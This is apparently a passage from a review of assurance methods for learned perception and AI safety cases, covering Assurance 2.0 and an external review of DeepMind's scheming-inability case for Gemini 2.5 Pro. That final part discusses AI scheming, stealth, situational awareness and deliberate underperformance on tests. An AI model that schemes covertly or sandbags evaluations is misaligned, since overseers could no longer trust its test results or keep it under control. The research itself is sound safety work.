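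Roy and colleagues set each runtime threshold at the 95th percentile of the training data, so the monitor flags between 5% and 10% of ordinary training images. At that rate, it would flag objects almost continuously in a car that classifies many of them every second.

The upper layer looks for familiar objects in the wrong setting, such as an elephant in a living room. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses two networks. One classifies an object by its appearance, the other also uses the surrounding objects, and a large disagreement between them counts as surprise. The researchers pasted objects into photographs to make 106,036 test images. The method scored 0.980 at ranking misplaced objects above ordinary ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Without the part that models context, it scored 0.589.

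A simpler baseline, which treated low classification confidence as a sign of a misplaced object, scored 0.043, far worse than guessing. Reversing its ranking would give 0.957, so high confidence alone would have picked out most of the misplaced objects, perhaps because pasted objects are unusually clear and complete. If so, the pasting may account for part of the 0.980 score.

Roy and colleagues also found that context raised accuracy on ordinary objects from 77% to 98% but lowered it on misplaced ones from 69% to 30%. The van example carries the same risk, because context misleads when something unusual is really there. The system should therefore treat disagreement as a warning rather than let context decide.

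The evidence closest to driving comes from nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded street scenes from Boston and Singapore. In *Building Trustworthy, Resilient and Interpretable AI*, Jha compares how well TrinityAI and ResNet, a standard image network, classify partly hidden objects.

| Share of object hidden | All objects, ResNet | All objects, TrinityAI | Bicycles, ResNet | Bicycles, TrinityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
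| None | 88.7% | 95.5% | 57.2% | 66.3% |
| 30% | 83.2% | 94.7% | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 79.2% | 93.1% | 2.4% | 31.4% |

Context clearly helps, but TrinityAI still misclassified more than two-thirds of half-hidden bicycles. This barely affects the overall figure because bicycles made up only 1% of the objects. The task also gave the system each object's location, so it could not reveal the red-car fault, in which the system misses an object entirely.

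Jha reports in the slides *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models* that a newer version, which uses general-purpose pretrained models, improved the detection of misplaced objects from 73.3% to 90.8% on one dataset and from 84.9% to 87.3% on another. He also lists quantitative, spatial and temporal reasoning as failure cases, and a car's second level would need all three. None of these experiments put the complete architecture in control of a real or simulated car.

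### Diverse defences

Rushby later relied less on the world model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, still find predictive processing attractive for combining different perception systems, but think it justifies only "modest confidence". In the designs they consider most credible, strong assurance comes from an independent monitor that serves as a conventional emergency backup. The learned layers mainly keep that backup from intervening too often.

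Suppose there is a cardboard box in the road. The main system recognises it and prepares to drive over it. The backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. A separate safety system, also learned but designed only to detect whether something is there, could have changed lanes earlier and avoided the emergency stop.

The benefit of a second perception system is hard to estimate. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. If just 1% of one system's failures also defeat the other, both fail together once in a million, a hundred times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish independence with more than modest confidence, because some situations are hard for any system. In San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the victim several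 yards. Two networks trained on different data might both have lacked an example of this. This objection weakens the large-error branch of the 2020 argument, which assumed that different kinds of sensor fail independently.

The backup also has limits. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency braking had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on side collisions at intersections. They propose several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions, and an assured detector to choose among them.

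### The robotaxi record

In 2020, Jha and colleagues wrote that learned perception would "always exhibit more failures than can be tolerated in safety-critical systems". Robotaxis now provide some evidence on this. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers.

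Waymo's own figures are stronger. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles, which implies about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that the company also claims 95% fewer serious crashes.

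If the standard is a human driver, the 2020 statement was too pessimistic about cars that rely on learned perception. It may still be true of the networks themselves, because crash counts measure the whole car, and other sensors or cautious planning may have compensated for the networks' mistakes. Jha and colleagues wanted that kind of protection, but the crash counts do not show which parts of the design provided it.

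Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. American roads see a little over 10 deaths per billion miles driven, so human drivers would cause about three deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. To show a hundredfold improvement with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about 30 billion miles without a death, roughly 110 times Waymo's total.

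A good assurance case could reduce the mileage needed. With no other information, a period without failures gives about even odds of another failure-free period of the same length. Bloomfield and Rushby cite statistical work in which, given 95% prior confidence that the system has no faults, a failure-free period ten times as long is likely. But that confidence has to come from understanding how the system works, which they consider infeasible at present for learned perception.

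## Judging confidence: Assurance 2.0 and a review of Google DeepMind's safety case

This kind of confidence is hard to judge even for conventional systems, because somebody has to decide when an assurance case is good enough. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed stricter rules for writing cases, which they think also make the cases easier to assess. Assessors may put a number on their confidence only after deciding, yes or no, whether the argument is sound.

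### Deductive steps

Assurance cases often rest on subclaims that only make the larger claim likely. In Assurance 2.0, the subclaims must entail the larger claim, meaning that it must be true if they all are. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that a step which only "strongly suggests" its conclusion is either a fallacy or lacks a subclaim, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw. Every step in an Assurance 2.0 case takes one of five forms.

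| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | "The room is comfortable" becomes "the room stays between 18 and 22 degrees" |
| Substitution | Moves from one property or object to an equivalent one | Full MC/DC test coverage supports "there is no unreachable code" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | One subclaim for each hazard |
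| Calculation | Computes one value from others | The thermostat's margin follows from sensor error, cooling rate and delay |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what it measured | A test report supports "the tests achieved full coverage" |

A step can also have a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the step to work. If a developer splits "the drone is safe" into one subclaim per hazard, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete and that the subclaims also cover combinations of hazards. A reviewer who doubts the list can then challenge the side-claim directly.

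Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what evidence measures from what it is useful for. For example, in the Second World War, American analysts counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The sample left out the planes that had crashed, so the count showed that a plane could survive many hits to the fuselage, not that the fuselage needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting armour where the survivors had no holes.

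### Theories and Clarissa's drone case

Much of an Assurance 2.0 case consists of theories, which are reusable pieces of argument, each about one method of assurance and with its own justification. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a theory whose top claim is "requirements for x are correct", where x could be the drone's fail-safe module. The theory has the precondition that the requirements for x are written in the CLEAR language, so nobody can apply it where it does not fit. Once experts have examined a theory thoroughly, it becomes "pre-certified", and reviewers of later cases only have to check that it suits the system and that the developer has used it properly.

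Theories resemble the reusable claims that Shankar prefers in an efficient argument. But Shankar values reuse mainly because it exposes flaws, while Bloomfield and Rushby emphasize that it saves reviewers work. These benefits can conflict, because reviewers who trust a pre-certified theory have less reason to look for its flaws.

Clarissa's assurance case for ArduCopter connects the two ARCOS projects. Varadarajan and colleagues built the case around a part of the system that other ARCOS researchers had implemented and verified. They cite a paper that Shankar co-wrote for that earlier work. To support the top claim, that the software is fit for purpose, they argue in three branches that the requirements capture what people want, that the software meets them, and that it has no unacceptable effects. The team used four theories, including one on static analysis, which it applied to results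 from the Checker Framework.

In that application, Varadarajan and colleagues give the type of code as binary, although the Checker Framework is for Java and the fail-safe's main functions are in C++. This may be a slip in the write-up, but a precondition should catch this sort of mismatch.

Clarissa's tools can catch some errors automatically. ASCE, Adelard's commercial editor for assurance cases, reports missing evidence and unresolved objections, and can build parts of a case from theories. Another program, s(CASP), checks a logical translation of the claims for contradictions. People still have to judge whether the justifications are good. In the ArduCopter case, most of the objections the team recorded concerned weak justifications or missing evidence.

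### Defeaters and residual doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby call a specific objection of this kind a defeater. It may target any part of the argument, and the claim it affects counts as unsupported until someone resolves it. If the defeater proves correct, the developer has to change the argument or the system. A mistaken defeater stays in the record with its answer, which saves time if a later reviewer has the same worry.

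An affected claim becomes "unsupported" rather than "false" because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, if the thermostat's calibration records turn out to be forged, the room may still be warm enough. The exception is an exact defeater, which directly denies a claim. Developers can use one to argue in reverse, starting from "the system is unsafe" and refuting every reason it might be. Bloomfield and Rushby now count exact defeaters as a sixth kind of step.

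Some researchers have proposed scoring a case by the share of its defeaters that the developer has resolved. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, note that such a score does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A case with nineteen trivial defeaters resolved and one fatal defeater unresolved would score 95%. Varadarajan and colleagues likewise value careful defeaters over numerous ones.

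Developers may leave a defeater unresolved as a residual doubt if its risk, meaning its likelihood combined with its worst consequences, is small enough. They also have to consider the total risk, since ten static-analysis warnings that depend on human review might be acceptable where a hundred would not. The work is finished when the case is indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

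This standard may be too demanding, since nobody can foresee every surprise. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it is very demanding but reply that indefeasible does not mean certain. A system built to survive one sensor failure might have two, and its developers can accept that doubt if experience shows that the risk is negligible. For less critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby would accept weaker evidence but still insist on a sound argument. They even allow a non-deductive step when no deductive one is credible, provided the developer records the gap.

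The reply makes the standard workable but leaves the hardest judgements in the side-claims. A hazard-by-hazard argument is deductive only if the list of hazards is complete. The evidence for that is usually that a competent team followed an accepted method, and such a team can still miss a hazard. The strict form helps reviewers find where a case relies on judgement but does not make that judgement more reliable.

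### Weighing evidence

A high probability that a claim is true does not mean the evidence is good. Suppose a reviewer is already 95% sure of a claim, C. The developer produces evidence, E, that would be 90% likely if C were true and 85% likely if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, the reviewer's new probability is

`P(C|E) = (0.95 × 0.90) / (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.85) ≈ 0.953`

That looks impressive, but nearly all of it was there before the evidence arrived. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which show how strongly evidence supports a claim. They name two of these after the economist John Maynard Keynes and the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good:

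`Keynes: log [ P(C|E) / P(C) ]`

`Good: log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]`

A score of zero means the evidence is irrelevant. With logarithms to base 10, this evidence scores about 0.001 on Keynes's measure and 0.025 on Good's. Suppose instead that the reviewer starts at 50%, and the evidence is 90% likely if the claim is true but 5% likely if it is false. The final probability is almost the same, 0.947, but the scores rise to 0.28 and 1.26.

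On Keynes's measure, a rise in confidence from 50% to 90% scores 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". That is near the maximum for a 50% starting point, since a rise to complete certainty would score only 0.30. Good's measure separates strong results better. If the reviewer ends at 99% instead of 90%, Good's score rises from 0.95 to 2.0, while Keynes's barely changes. This is a practical reason to follow Bloomfield and Rushby's recommendation to use more than one measure.

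The same mathematics gives more weight to varied evidence. After a program has passed a thousand tests, another pass adds little because it is expected. Static analysis can add more because it might have revealed something the tests could not.

### A figure for the whole case

After judging a case sound, assessors can combine their confidence in its parts. Bloomfield and Rushby's original cautious rule was the sum of doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence. If the parts of an argument have doubts of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, the doubt about the top claim is at most 0.06, so confidence is at least 94%. The rule holds regardless of how the doubts depend on each other.

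The rule becomes useless for large cases. With a hundred parts, each with a doubt of 0.01, the total doubt reaches 1 and the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. Removing evidence also raises the guaranteed confidence, because it removes a doubt from the sum. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in a note added to their paper that they no longer recommended the rule for general use.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) choose a rule according to how the subclaims support the larger claim. Their example has three subclaims, with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

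| Rule | When it applies | Confidence in the larger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | Nobody knows how the subclaims depend on each other | At least 0.55 |
| Product of confidences | All must hold, and they are independent | 0.612 |
| Average | Each covers a separate, equal share of the risks | 0.85 |
| Product of doubts | Each addresses the same concerns in an independent way | 0.997 |

The choice of rule matters more here than small changes in the inputs. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, considered a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This requires the developer to detect a new kind of attack (48% confidence), then update the safety case (81%), then take the system offline (56%). Each stage depends on the one before, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the figures and get about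 22%, whereas the sum of doubts gives zero confidence.

The new method has its own problem when assessors are unsure which rule applies. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90%. If the methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the methods are independent, and get about 89.5%. This makes adding static analysis appear to weaken the case, because the calculation leaves out the possibility that the methods overlap. Even if they overlap completely, testing still provides 95%, so the overall confidence is at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

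### Can anyone trust the numbers?

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve earlier methods and got implausible results from all of them by altering the inventors' examples. In one case, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In other examples, many strong subclaims concealed a very weak one.

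Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods use one number to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, assessors would reject a case with a nearly worthless hazard list before calculating anything. The new method gives 76.5% confidence in safety when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%. These results are more sensible, but a 15% chance that the list omits a hazard looks like a credible doubt, so it is unclear why the 85% case should have passed the soundness check.

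Graydon and Holloway also complained that inventors of such methods rarely test them in controlled experiments or against historical cases, and offer an illustrative example instead. This criticism still applies to Bloomfield and Rushby, who answer the counterexamples with calculations but report no trial of whether assessors who use their figures make better decisions. They do say that the absolute values mean little, and that the numbers are for comparing arguments or deciding where more evidence is worth gathering. Practitioners seem unconvinced. Barrett and colleagues note that only one of the 19 interviewed by Diemert and colleagues was positive about quantitative methods.

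### The DeepMind safety case

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The top claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, so the case does not have to prove that the model's goals are good.

The argument has two premises. The first is that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both premises are true, it follows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind supported its claims about the model's abilities by testing it on proxy tasks.

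In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) assessed the case using Assurance 2.0. Rushby and Shankar were not co-authors. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit and commended DeepMind for publishing it and its tests.

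Their most basic objections were that the case did not define "severe harm" and contained no model of the system. They had to choose their own threshold for severe harm: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case also left unclear whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and other software around it, and whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. An assessor needs this information to decide how much confidence is enough.

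They then challenged a premise behind the stealth requirement, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Two software failures caused such harm without anyone needing exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

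CrowdStrike is the stronger counterexample because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both incidents refute the premise as a general statement, but they were accidents at other companies, so they do not show how often DeepMind's oversight would stop deliberate sabotage. DeepMind had described its support for the premise as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees.

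Two reviewers tried to weigh the test results with confirmation measures. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but wrote that "the outputs were not directly useful". The probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much for precise scores to be meaningful. The reviewers instead gave their judgment in words. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks ("something measured"), and weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment ("something useful"). They reached the same verdict on situational awareness.

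The reviewers did not calculate overall confidence, because the argument had not passed the earlier checks. DeepMind had listed some defeaters of its own without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers also wanted evidence that the model had not deliberately underperformed on the tests, and evidence about DeepMind's processes and organisation as well as its product.

Some of their criticisms depend on the purpose of the case. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or meant it as research. They also listed its "either/or" premise as a departure from the approved format, but nothing is logically wrong with such a premise.

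The review is encouraging evidence that outsiders can find important problems with modest effort. It is weaker evidence about Assurance 2.0 itself, because one of the method's inventors took part and no second team reviewed the case without it. The reviewers began with an unstructured reading, but the main text does not distinguish the concerns they found then from those they found later by using the method. They call their paper a first response in what could be a longer exchange with a developer. The closest earlier work they cite is by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

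### Warnings about AI

Bloomfield and Rushby have been cautious about extending their methods to AI. They write that the reasons for believing a system is safe must already exist in its design, because an assurance case cannot create them. Machine-learning systems may lack the structure that would provide such reasons, so a developer who writes a case after training one may have nothing suitable to put in it.

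Testing cannot make up for this when the stakes are very high. Critical failures on airliners must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Aviation also relies on a thorough understanding of critical components, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI.

They recommend focusing on the system around the model. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) begins its questions for developers of AI safety frameworks with "What is the system?" Their position paper later that year, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argues for reversing the shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". A language model that employees use for many different tasks is harder to protect in this way than a car with a conventional emergency brake. The developer would first have to specify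 those tasks, what the model can access and how its actions are checked, details the reviewers could not find in DeepMind's case.
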